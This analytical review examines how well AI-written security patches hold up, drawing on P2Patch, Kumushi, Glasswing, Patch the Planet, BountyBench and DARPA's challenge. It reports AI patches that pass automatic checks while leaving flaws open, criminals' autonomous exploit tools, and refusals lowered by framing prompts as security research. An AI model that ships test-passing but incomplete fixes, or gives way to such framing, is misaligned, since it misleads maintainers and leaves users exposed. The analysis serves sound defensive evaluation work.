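GLM 5.2 had both the highest bypass rate and the best final scores, so a high bypass rate is not necessarily a sign of poor patches. Its attacking agent may have been better at finding gaps, which gave the patching agent more to correct. Because the same model did both jobs, the table doesn't show how much of the bypass rate was due to weak first patches and how much to a skilled attacker.

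GPT-5.6-luna scored low mainly because it had no accepted patch for 35 of the flaws. On the 66 it repaired, its patches blocked an average of 90.9% of the attacks that the upstream fix blocks. In 26 of the 35 failures, reviewers rejected a patch that had passed every automatic check. Without their review, GPT-5.6-luna would have appeared to repair 92 flaws instead of 66.

Iranmanesh and colleagues also compared P2Patch with LoopRepair and with San2Patch and PatchAgent, two of the systems tested on PVBench. All four ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and each comparison used the C and C++ flaws found in both the other system's benchmark and the researchers' own. On the attacks that the upstream fix blocks, P2Patch scored 92.2% against San2Patch's 60.8%, 93.0% against LoopRepair's 32.5%, and 92.9% against PatchAgent's 83.6%. LoopRepair had reported patches for 30 of 40 flaws, each checked against a single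 crashing input. Its patches blocked every attack in the set for only 10 of the 39 flaws the researchers could measure.

The repeated attacks explain only a small part of the difference from San2Patch and LoopRepair. Across all 41 C and C++ flaws, a single pass by Claude Code with a detailed report scored 85.7%, and P2Patch scored 91.3%. The single pass was already well ahead of those two systems, which were tested on most of the same flaws. Those systems also started with different information. San2Patch, for example, began with a crashing input instead of a report that pointed to the relevant code.

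### Looking for the root cause before patching

Kumushi, the tool in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (May 2026), also uses many attacks on one flaw, but collects them before anyone writes a patch. A fuzzer spends up to 12 hours altering the original crashing input and keeps the variants that still crash the program. Kumushi replays each variant and records which functions run. A function that appears in many of these crashes is more likely to be connected to the root cause than one in only a few.

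Kumushi adds functions named in the crash report and others linked to them by calls or shared data. It then ranks all the candidates and gives the patching agent the top 20. It chooses these partly to cover different source files, so that the agent doesn't settle on one explanation too early.

Kumushi's developers designed it this way after studying 24 flaws that PatchAgent had failed to repair in ten attempts each. For nine of them, PatchAgent never examined the right place in the code. For another nine, it examined the right line but edited something else, apparently because of the other code it had read. For the remaining six, it worked on the right line but couldn't write a patch that compiled and stopped the crash.

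In the main test, Kumushi's patches passed the automatic checks in 85% of cases, compared with 72% for PatchAgent and 2% for LoopRepair. LoopRepair's result may be a poor measure of its patches, because the analysis engine it depends on had failed to run on any of the 24 flaws in the earlier study.

In a blind comparison of patches for the 144 flaws that both tools had patched, the experts preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 flaws and Codex's for 39, and considered the other 37 pairs equally good. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The automatic checks had included replaying crashing variants made by a fuzzer, so the experts were probably responding to something that those variants did not reveal.

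Kumushi's variants help the agent find the right place to edit, but they can't reveal a gap that depends on how the agent wrote its patch. P2Patch looks for such gaps, but its patching agent could respond to each bypass with another narrow check and never repair the root cause. Kumushi's ranking could guide the first patch, and P2Patch's attacker could then test it. Neither group tested the other's system, so it is unknown whether the patches that experts preferred would also be harder to bypass.

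### How attackers use published fixes

Anyone who reads an open-source fix can see which code was wrong and often what kind of input caused the problem. Attackers can use this against people who haven't installed the update and, if the fix is incomplete, against people who have. They can study a few changed lines for cases the fix misses instead of searching the whole program for an unknown flaw. In plexus-utils, those lines would have led an attacker to the text comparison.

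P2Patch's attacking agent has the same advantage because it can see the changes. Its success rate doesn't apply to published fixes, since it attacked patches that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and no maintainer had accepted. But the result shows that a cheap model can often use a patch to find a working bypass, and an attacker could use such a model the same way.

Gaps in published fixes can also stay open long enough to be worth finding. Iranmanesh and colleagues traced 23 upstream gaps through the projects' later history. Developers closed 14 of them, after a median of just over two years, but the other nine were still open in August 2026. The researchers reported these privately to the projects and withheld the attacks from their public release. They caution that an open gap may not be exploitable, because some can only be reached through a library function or command-line tool that may never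 receive an attacker's input.

Criminals have begun to analyse patches automatically. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, describes attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. One tool in the report, exploit_agent, was running on a server its operator had left exposed. Matthews's *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (2026) reports that the tool examined software updates, identified the flaws they fixed and created attacks on computers that had not yet been updated. It could then try those attacks without a person directing each step.

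Google's researchers also found stolen data on the server. The operator seemed especially interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not say how many organisations the tool had broken into. Matthews adds that some AI-written exploits failed and that autonomous tools often left traces that security teams could recognise.

As Matthews describes it, exploit_agent depends on people being slow to update. A complete fix would be as useful to it as an incomplete one, so the finding is not evidence that criminals are searching fixes for gaps. P2Patch suggests criminals could do this, because its attacker does much the same work with a different target.

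Many attacks do not depend on a patch, and better fixes cannot stop those that happen before one exists. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports that the mean time to exploit has fallen to minus seven days, so that attackers often exploit a flaw a week before its patch exists. The figure comes from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. It is compatible with a comment from John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, that attackers mostly pursue known, unfixed problems. A few flaws exploited long before they were fixed can make the mean negative, even if most attacks came after the patch.

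### When the attacker finds nothing

A confirmed bypass proves that a patch is incomplete, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the patch is complete. P2Patch's attacking agent found no bypass for 58 of the 99 patches it examined, yet some of those 58 still had gaps.

P2Patch produced 98 accepted patches, and 22 of them let through at least one held-out attack that the upstream fix blocks. The published results for individual flaws show that in at least six of those 22 cases, including hutool, the attacking agent had found no bypass, even though a person had written an attack that worked.

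One reason may be that the search can end early. In the researchers' pseudocode, it stops the first time the attacking agent proposes no bypass or proposes one that doesn't work, so a patch can survive because of a single bad attempt. In four of the Claude Haiku 4.5 runs and 12 of the GLM 5.2 runs, the attacking agent was still finding bypasses in the fourth and final round. The patching agent repaired those bypasses too, but the attacking agent had no further round to test the repairs.

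A failed search for a bypass is stronger evidence that a patch is complete if the same attacker, with the same budget, usually succeeds against incomplete patches. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patches are incomplete. If the attacker finds a bypass in half of those, 80 patches survive (the 60 complete ones and the 20 it missed), so a surviving patch still has a 25% chance of being incomplete. If it finds a bypass in 90% of the incomplete patches, 64 patches survive and only 4 of them, about 6%, are incomplete.

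These numbers are invented, and P2Patch's bypass rate can't replace them because it depends on both how often patches are incomplete and how often the attacker finds the gaps. Researchers could measure the attacker's skill separately by giving it the 40 upstream fixes with known gaps and counting how many it bypasses.

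## What happens to AI-written fixes after release

Researchers can attack a benchmark patch minutes after a model writes it. A fix for software that people use goes through more stages. Someone proposes it, often through a pull request, which is a request to change a project's code. A maintainer reviews the change and may merge it, the project ships it in a release, and users install that release. Months later, someone may discover that the fix was incomplete. AI companies have published figures for the stages up to the merge or release, but many of those figures count flaws that AI found and people fixed, so they reveal little about the quality of AI-written fixes.

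### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and reports what its models find to the maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that only this open-source work appears in the public record, not the fixes that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products.

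Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gave these totals on November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by the project | 629 |

Anthropic also keeps a ledger of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The security company VulnCheck reviewed that ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and counted a lower number, with only 217 entries marked as fixed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

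Of the flaws Anthropic had reported, projects had fixed about 4% by the ledger's count and 12% by the dashboard's. VulnCheck instead compares the 217 fixed flaws with all 37,966 candidates, which gives a fix rate of about 0.6%, but most of those candidates had not reached maintainers, so they couldn't respond to them.

KIberblick treats the ledger's 217 fixed entries as part of the dashboard's 629 patched flaws, but the gap between the two counts has grown. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed entries in the ledger in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws. By November the ledger had gained 15 fixes and the dashboard 208. Garrity, who wrote both VulnCheck reviews, concluded from the ledger that fixes had stalled. The dashboard figures suggest that fixes continued, but slowly compared with the 11,813 candidates that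 Claude models added over the same period.

Even 12% may understate the share of real flaws that now have a fix, because some of the reports may be false positives, which will never lead to a security fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review and warns that these may include false positives. By early November, the maintainers of cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. They had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

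Maintainers wrote the fixes that Anthropic counts. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes the small number partly to the time people need to design a patch. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The 217 and the 629 therefore mostly reflect how fast maintainers, many of them volunteers, can work through a queue, and are not evidence of how well Claude repairs flaws.

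Future counts of patched flaws may be harder to interpret. By October 8, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company therefore began offering maintainers a free scanner so that they could assess the findings themselves. The reports include proposed fixes, according to Gooding's *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (2026). Anthropic would count a flaw as patched whether the maintainer merged Claude's proposal, rewrote it, or ignored it and wrote a new fix.

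That count includes any flaw for which a patch landed after the report, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), even if nobody replayed the PoC or looked for another way to exploit the flaw. When projects fixed flaws without announcing it, Anthropic used Claude to search for the patches. Some patches may not be a response to the report, since projects also find flaws on their own. Garrity found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

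Four findings on the dashboard have two CVE numbers each, a possible sign that some bugs were repaired more than once. The title of one, in the operating system FreeBSD, names two separate bugs, which probably explains the second number. The titles of the other three, in the remote-desktop software FreeRDP, the encryption library wolfSSL and the communication library open62541, each describe a single bug. Their second numbers might mean that the first fix was incomplete, or only that two people registered the same flaw. Someone would have to compare the patches to find out.

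### Patch the Planet

OpenAI's Patch the Planet, part of its wider Daybreak security initiative, comes closer to a field test of AI-assisted repair because its participants submit code as well as reports. In the first week, Trail of Bits engineers working with models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber opened 64 pull requests across 19 projects. Maintainers had merged 37 of them (58%) when Trail of Bits published its account. The engineers also filed 51 issues, and projects had fixed and closed 19 of those by then.

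The 58% is not a success rate for AI security fixes, because many of the other pull requests were still waiting for a decision and an unknown share of the 37 had nothing to do with vulnerabilities. At python.org, for example, the engineers added an automatic security check of the project's build scripts. At PyPI, which distributes Python packages, they made a confirmation message for administrators clearer. Trail of Bits suggests that its best contributions were neither bug fixes nor security fixes. Its public total also leaves out work that went through private channels and does not separate code written by a model from code written or corrected by an engineer.

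Maintainers wrote some of the most important fixes themselves. Trail of Bits privately reported flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers. In some cases, the library applied memory limits only after it had stored an attacker's data. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

They did the same for a more serious flaw in PHP. The security company Calif found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's October 21 update, *Patch the Planet*. PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes and the release, while OpenAI and companies such as Wiz and Cloudflare helped with research and coordination. In both cases AI helped defenders by saving them much of the search, but neither case is evidence of how well AI repairs flaws.

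By October 13, the programme had confirmed 1,137 issues, of which 76% were still waiting for a patch, according to Yang (2026) in *OpenAI拟收购安全初创公司Trail of Bits*, a short news report on preliminary talks for OpenAI to buy Trail of Bits. These figures imply that about 270 issues were no longer waiting roughly four months after the programme began. Yang does not say who wrote their patches.

1Password's researchers criticised two of the programme's patches but did not pick them at random, so these cases can't be used to estimate how many of the others are faulty.

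### Fixes that a model did write

Google DeepMind's CodeMender is a clearer case because the AI agent writes the patches. When the company announced CodeMender in October 2025, it reported that 72 of the agent's security fixes had gone into open-source projects over the previous six months. Google's researchers reviewed each patch before submitting it, so each of these fixes had passed human checks at both Google and the project. The figure is more than a year old, and it doesn't include the patches reviewers discarded or show how many of the 72 later needed correction.

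Claude Security is an Anthropic product that scans companies' code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's May update. Anthropic attributes the speed partly to companies fixing their own code, which meant they didn't have to wait for volunteer maintainers. The update does not mention any later check of the patches.

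If these patches failed as often as Opus 4.7's PoC-blocking patches did in the tests by Le and colleagues, roughly 700 of the 2,100 would be faulty. The real number could be much lower, because the customers' flaws may have been simpler and their engineers may have corrected patches before using them. Someone independent would have to read a random sample of the patches to find out.

TNW (2026) reported in August that a person must still approve every patch from Anthropic's Mythos scans. Anthropic also put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security. Some of the grants will pay for automated scanning and patching that other projects can copy, so the number of AI-written fixes in public code is likely to grow.

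### Between the merge and the user

A merged fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Anthropic cautions that its count of patched flaws doesn't guarantee that the patches are widely used. Neither its dashboard nor the first-week account of Patch the Planet includes installation figures.

Open-source projects often collect fixes for a periodic release, which users download themselves or receive through an intermediary such as a Linux distribution. Attackers can exploit this delay because the changed code is already public. A 2017 study of human-written patches, cited in the survey by Li, Shezan and colleagues, examined the timing for about 3,100 flaws. More than half of the fixes had been in the public code for over a week before anyone announced the flaw. A model that writes patches faster does not shorten that wait.

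### How often human fixes fail

The estimate that about 12% of security patches are defective comes from the same 2017 study. Its researchers searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same CVE number or the original fix. They found 682 flaws with more than one change. For 242 of these, the developers made all the changes within 24 hours, so the researchers treated each set of changes as a single fix delivered in pieces.

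The researchers then read the changes for 50 of the remaining 440 flaws. The first fix was incomplete in 26 cases and introduced a new error in 17. Four cases had both problems. Applied to the whole collection, these results mean about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% introduced an error.

The survey by Li, Shezan and colleagues describes the 5% as new vulnerabilities, but the original study counted any new error that developers later had to correct. The 12% total includes four overlapping cases twice, and counting them once brings it to about 11%. Because the researchers read only 50 cases, sampling error alone could put the true share of incomplete fixes between about 5% and 9%.

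The true share is probably higher than the 2017 study's estimate, because its search found only gaps that developers had noticed, repaired and linked to the earlier fix. Trail of Bits found a higher rate, 12.5%, in its consulting work. It looked at different flaws and software, but its rate was probably higher partly because it assessed the fixes directly instead of relying on others to have found the problems.

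People also make some of the same mistakes as AI agents. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) identifies three common causes of incomplete fixes. Some developers were misled by superficial features of the crash, some overlooked similar modules, and some introduced logic errors. The first mistake resembles the crash-site checks that agents often write, and the second resembles the AI patch for mruby that protected only one routine.

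In the 2017 study, incomplete human fixes took a median of about six months to correct, compared with about one month for fixes that introduced an error. One likely reason is that ordinary users run into broken features, while a remaining security gap can go unnoticed until someone looks for it.

Patch the Planet began in June 2026. If its fixes follow the same pattern, fewer than half of the corrections that incomplete fixes eventually receive would have appeared by the end of November. Finding no corrections by then would therefore be weak evidence that the fixes are sound.

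### The rise in broken fixes in 2026

*Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the share of open-source fixes on GitHub later reported as broken rose about eightfold in 2026, after years of being low and steady. The finding comes from Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the company Terra Security, who searched every published CVE record and every security advisory reviewed by GitHub for cases in which a later advisory described an earlier fix as incomplete or open to bypass.

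The results Markovic reports do not separate AI-written patches from human ones, so they can't show whether AI patches caused the rise. Fixes may have become worse, or more people may be looking for gaps in them, with better tools. Anthropic reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Someone with such a model can examine old human fixes as easily as new AI ones.

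The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Yomtov also found that later advisories reported fixes for these flaws as broken about four times as often as fixes for other flaws from the same vendors. Yomtov thinks this is probably because more people study the patches for exploited flaws.

Some kinds of fix also seem more fragile than others. Roundcube, a webmail program, had a flaw that let attackers make the server contact addresses of their choice. In March 2026, its developers blocked links to private addresses, but their check missed the same addresses written in other ways, as well as domain names that led to them. Closing those gaps took three more CVEs, released in May, July and August. Yomtov found that broken fixes disproportionately involved types of flaw that developers usually fix with a list of blocked inputs. If AI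 agents write more checks of this kind than people do, they could be contributing to the rise, but testing that would require knowing who wrote each fix.

Yomtov's search probably misses some failures. In February 2026, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the hacking group APT28 was exploiting. Akamai, an internet security company, later found a way around the patch, which Microsoft fixed in April under a new CVE number. The new advisory does not mention the earlier flaw, so a search for advisories that describe an earlier fix as incomplete could easily miss this case.

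### What a maintainer's approval adds

A merged fix is better evidence of a good repair than a blocked PoC. Maintainers know what their software is supposed to do, and a PHP maintainer would probably have noticed that the AI patch for `range()` rejected a legitimate call. They may also know which other functions share the same mistake. Since they will maintain the code for years, they have a reason to reject a check that hides a problem instead of removing it.

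Maintainers can also ask for changes before they merge a fix. These changes improve the fix but make the merge harder to interpret as evidence of the model's ability. If a reviewer points out an attack route that the agent missed and the agent then blocks it, users get a sound fix, but the agent would have failed without the reviewer's help.

Reviewers still miss mistakes, even in projects they know well, as they did with the faulty human-written fixes for plexus-utils and Copy Fail. An unfamiliar patch that looks tidy and passes every test may be at least as hard to judge.

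The number of AI-generated reports may be making reviews less thorough. According to Garrity, among the Glasswing findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Someone has to work out which reports are urgent before reviewing any patches. Since October 26, cURL has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues because it receives so many. Maintainers with so many reports to handle have less time to check whether a flaw can be reached by a second route.

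A high acceptance rate can also reflect which patches people choose to submit. Wheeler notes that AI can be especially good at flaws that need a change in only one place. If engineers mainly submit AI patches for such flaws and discard doubtful patches, maintainers may accept nearly all the patches they receive. Those patches would be useful to the projects, but their acceptance would not show that the model can repair a flaw that spans several files.

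A refusal doesn't necessarily mean that a patch is faulty, either. A maintainer may turn down a sound patch because it doesn't fit the project's style or because writing another is quicker than checking it. The aiohttp maintainers fixed their eight flaws within hours, so an outside patch might have saved them little time.

### Fixes that nobody has attacked

For years after release, an incomplete fix can have the same public record as a sound one, with no new CVE, follow-up patch or user complaint.

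Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 fixes are incomplete. If people closely study one fix in ten, and find the gap in half of the incomplete ones they study, they will report an average of one broken fix per 100. Anyone relying on those reports would put the failure rate at 1% instead of 20%. If people later study eight fixes in ten just as closely, the reported rate rises to 8%. Greater scrutiny could therefore produce an eightfold rise like the one Yomtov found without any change in how well developers or models repair flaws.

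Fixes for Glasswing flaws may have received little of this scrutiny. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. If Yomtov is right that exploitation draws people to a patch, few people will have looked for gaps in the fixes for the other 440.

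## From repair scores to claims that AI favours defenders

Nobody yet knows how many AI-written fixes hold up after release, but several organisations have said that AI gives defenders an advantage. In DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the agency's director, Stephen Winchell, said that technology from the challenge "will give defenders a much-needed edge". In *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (2025), Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote that AI can create "a new, decisive advantage for cyber defenders". *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) described three of the eight AI agents it tested as "more capable at defense".

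Of these, only the BountyBench claim rests directly on repair scores. DARPA's claim rests partly on them and partly on how many flaws the competing systems found. Google's post contains no repair score.

### BountyBench

BountyBench comes closest to a direct test, because the same agents attack and repair the same flaws. Its 40 flaws come from 25 software systems, and each earned the person who reported it a payment called a bug bounty. Agents had up to three attempts at each task. In the detection task, an agent had to find an unknown flaw in a system and prove it with a working exploit. In the exploit task, it was given a report of a particular flaw and had to write an attack that produced a specified result. In the patching task, it was given details of the flaw and had to repair the code.

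One flaw was in Lunary, a platform for developing AI applications. Any user could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked who owned it. To exploit this, an agent had to log in as one user and delete a particular project belonging to another. To repair the flaw, one agent added a condition to the database command so that the command deletes a project only if the user's organisation owns it.

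Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested each patch by running the project's tests, some checks on the server and database, and then a single exploit they had written. They caution that a patch could pass and still leave the flaw partly open or break other code. The table shows the three agents they considered better at defence and, for comparison, two agents they built around similar models.

| Agent and model | Flaws patched | Flaws exploited | Wrong patches needed to erase the lead |
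|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| Codex CLI, o3 | 36 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 17 of 36 (47%) |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 36 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 23 of 36 (64%) |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking mode) | 24 of 40 | 27 of 40 | No lead |
| Custom agent, o3 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 | No lead |

The last column is calculated from the published scores. Claude Code patched 12 more flaws than it exploited, so that gap disappears if 12 of its 35 patches are wrong.

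That number is realistic. When reviewers read the patches that Claude Code, also using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote for flaws in DARPA's competition, they found no correct patch for 38% of the flaws on which it had passed the automatic tests. At that rate, Claude Code would have about 22 correct repairs on BountyBench and 23 exploits. The two sets of flaws are different, so this is not a corrected score, but it shows how little error would change the result. Codex CLI with o4-mini would still have more repairs than exploits at the same rate.

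Exploit scores are less prone to this kind of error, because an attack has to work on the vulnerable program and fail on the repaired one, which is hard to achieve by accident.

The lead also depends on the software around the model. The o3 model patched 36 flaws when run in Codex CLI but only 14 when run in the custom agent. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex CLI and Claude Code benefited from their built-in tools for reading and editing files, which the custom agents lacked. If so, the scores show that companies had built good tools for writing code, and attackers could build equally good tools for writing exploits.

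Refusals may have lowered some of the attack scores. In Codex CLI, o3 refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time and o4-mini 11.2%, but in the custom agent o3 refused 0.37% of the time. The custom agents' instructions presented the work as legitimate security research, and an attacker could write similar instructions.

Allowing three attempts probably helps the patching score more than it would help a real defender. An attacker can see when an exploit works and discard the failures, but a defender with three plausible patches has to work out which one is right without the researchers' hidden exploit to test them.

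The defenders' lead mostly disappears when the agents aren't told where the flaw is. The best agent, Codex CLI with o3, succeeded in 12.5% of the detection tasks. Success requires a working exploit, so an attacker would already have what they need, while a defender would still have to write a patch and get users to install it.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues also calculate that the agents completed patching tasks worth $69,508 and detection tasks worth $9,700. Both totals combine all eight agents' results, so they count the same flaw again each time another agent patches it. No single agent's patches were worth more than $14,422. The researchers did not estimate the dollar value of the damage the exploits could do, so the totals can't be used to compare defenders with attackers.

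Even without these problems, scores of 90% for patching and 47.5% for exploiting would not mean that defenders are winning. Adding one ownership check takes a different amount of work from writing an attack. The consequences also differ, because a defender who patches nine flaws out of ten still leaves one open, and that may be enough for an attacker who can exploit half of all flaws.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

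In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. Together they found 54 of the 63 flaws planted by the organisers, and patched 43. DARPA's announcement understates this result by saying that they patched 68% of the flaws they identified. They patched 68% of all 63 planted flaws, and 80% of the 54 they found.

Earlier versions of these figures used a total of 70 flaws, which DARPA later corrected to 63. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* uses the old total and gives 77% found and 61% patched. A DARPA podcast also uses the old total.

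DARPA also reports an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and about $152 per successful task, which it compares with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. However, according to the stage presentation, a successful task could be a crashing input, a patch, an assessment of someone else's bug report or a bundle linking such results, so $152 is not the price of a fix. The winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, cost about $103,300 to run, including the cost of finding the flaws, and produced 31 patches that the organisers counted as accurate, or about $3,300 per patch.

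Officials drew broad conclusions from the results. Andrew Carney, who managed the competition, said the teams had shown they can "patch real software quickly" (Cybersecurity Dive). Kathleen Fisher of DARPA said "the world is different" now (Nextgov, *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, 2025). Jennifer Roberts of the US health research agency ARPA-H hoped the tools would help make hospital ransomware "a thing of the past" (The Record, *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*, 2025).

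Carney's statement is the easiest to support. The organisers tested each patch against their own crashing inputs and those from every team, which is much stricter than replaying one PoC. DARPA counted 18 real flaws that the systems found and nobody had planted, with patches for 11. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later review of the competition, reports 25 such flaws, with patches for 12.

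Shen and colleagues cite the same review as showing that 16% to 38% of patches by Team Atlanta and Claude Code were semantically wrong although they had passed every automatic check. This is a useful warning about patch quality, but it is easily misread because the two percentages come from different measurements.

The 38% figure comes from a manual review of patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times on each of the 63 flaws and gave it the PoC and the sanitizer's report. For 53 flaws, at least one patch passed the automatic checks. Two reviewers then read the passing patches and found a correct one for 33 flaws, which left 20 of the 53 (37.7%) without one. A flaw counted as fixed if any of the three runs produced a correct patch, so the error rate for a single run may be higher.

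In one case, Claude Code and a simpler repair agent patched the source files named in the crash report for Mongoose, a networking library, but the program used a combined copy of the code that neither agent had changed. In another, a patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

The 16% comes from the competition's scoring, in which the organisers counted 31 of Atlantis's 37 patches (83.8%) as accurate. A patch could count as inaccurate because it didn't stop the crashing inputs or because another patch already covered the same flaw. A wrong patch could also count as accurate if no team had an input that exposed the mistake. The share of Atlantis patches that were semantically wrong could therefore be higher or lower than 16%.

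Other teams did much worse on this measure. Theori finished third although only 31.7% of its patches were accurate. The rules penalised errors lightly, so a team with as many wrong submissions as right ones lost about 6% of its points on a challenge. The same mix would probably be a bigger problem for a maintainer who had to sort through it.

If the 43 successful patches had failed manual review as often as Claude Code's did, about 27 would remain. This estimate is pessimistic because the organisers had already tested those patches against more inputs. Even then, automatic systems would have repaired more than two-fifths of the planted flaws. Some results were also too low for reasons unrelated to repair ability. Two of the top three systems stopped working partway through the final, and simpler agents later repaired nine flaws that no competing system had patched.

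Better patching is good evidence that defenders can do more than before. It can't show that they gained more than attackers, because the competition had no attackers. The teams had to produce inputs that caused a crash or other abnormal behaviour, but they didn't have to break into a defended system. Nobody attacked another team's patches either. Zhang, Park and colleagues suggest adding such attacks to future competitions.

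Roberts's hope about ransomware is a bigger step. It depends on hospitals installing the fixes and on criminals having no other way in.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rely on

In *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025), Anthropic wrote that AI's effect on cybersecurity had reached "an inflection point". As evidence, it cited DARPA's competition, new flaws found by AI companies, and criminals and spies who had used Claude. One criminal had run a data extortion scheme that would previously have needed a whole team. Anthropic argued that defenders should adopt AI quickly so that attackers would not gain the advantage, but it did not claim that defenders were ahead.

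The post does include a repair score, and it is low. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch known flaws, then asked Claude to compare the patches with human-written ones. Claude judged 15% equivalent. Anthropic points out that such comparisons undercount good patches. It also considers patching harder than finding flaws, because the model has to remove the vulnerability without changing what the program does.

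The same post shows how much repeated attempts can help an attacker. With one attempt and a $2 limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the known flaws in CyberGym from a description. With 30 attempts, which cost about $45 per flaw, it reproduced 66.7%.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published in June, makes a stronger case for defenders. It says that patching has replaced discovery as the bottleneck and that vulnerability reports "on their own, do not protect anyone". But its three benchmark results measure finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 85.6% on CyberGym and 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, which requires a model to find flaws and demonstrate them. On ExploitGym, which requires working exploits, it scored 39.5%, compared with 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

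A higher ExploitGym score helps defenders only if they can use the model and attackers can't. OpenAI limits GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders, so its argument depends partly on controlling access. The defenders' advantage would shrink once attackers had a model of similar ability.

OpenAI also reports that its scanner, Codex Security, had automatically classified more than 500,000 findings as fixed, and that human reviewers had marked another 70,000 as fixed. The announcement describes no independent attacks on these fixes. OpenAI says that people should keep control over which changes to apply, and that it was still evaluating the model on real repairs.

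Google's claim of a "decisive advantage" appeared in Kotsovinos and Flynn's post announcing CodeMender. They say that CodeMender looks for root causes and has other AI agents criticise its patches before a person approves them. These are sensible precautions against the mistakes found on PatchBench, but the post gives no figure for how well they work. Google Cloud later promoted a preview of CodeMender with customers' praise, including a statement from the brokerage Robinhood that CodeMender's fixes were validated and did not disrupt the business. Robinhood's statement is some evidence that the tool is useful, but not of how often its fixes fail.

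### From a fixed flaw to a prevented attack

A repair score can support a claim about attacks only if several other things also happen:

1. Defenders find the flaw early enough to do something about it.
2. A model writes a fix that passes the tests.
3. The fix closes the hole, including to attacks that the tests left out.
4. The people who use the software install the fix.
5. Attackers who would have used that flaw do not get in another way.

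To conclude that AI favours defenders, one has to compare the attacks that AI repairs prevent with the extra attacks that the same models make possible. Stricter tests such as PatchBench give some evidence about whether a patch fixes the vulnerability, but no benchmark score measures whether the patch gets installed or what attackers do next.

The score of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best agent on PatchBench, depends heavily on the choice of test. If it worked on 1,000 flaws and did as well as it did there, it would block the known attack on 972 of them. On 817, it would also block the other attacks in PatchBench's set, and on 592 it would do so without failing any behaviour check. So 155 flaws (972 minus 817) would look fixed but still be open to attack. For another 225, the patches would block the attacks but change what the program does or fail the project's tests.

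Now take a system with ten such flaws. If the chance of closing each one is *p*, the chance of closing all ten is *p* multiplied by itself ten times, and the chance that at least one stays open is:

```
1 − p^10
```

The table applies this to several estimates.

| Basis for the estimate | Chance that one flaw stays open | Average number open out of ten | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|---|
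| PatchBench, known attack only | 2.8% | 0.3 | 25% |
| Human first attempts, Trail of Bits | 12.5% | 1.3 | 74% |
| PatchBench, all attacks in the set | 18.3% | 1.8 | 87% |
| PatchBench, also counting the 18 patches that reviewers rejected | 26.8% | 2.7 | 96% |

Based on the PoC score, a reader would expect the agent to close all ten flaws three times out of four. On the stricter score, it does so only about one time in eight. It still closes about eight of the ten on average, which the 87% chance of leaving at least one open does not show.

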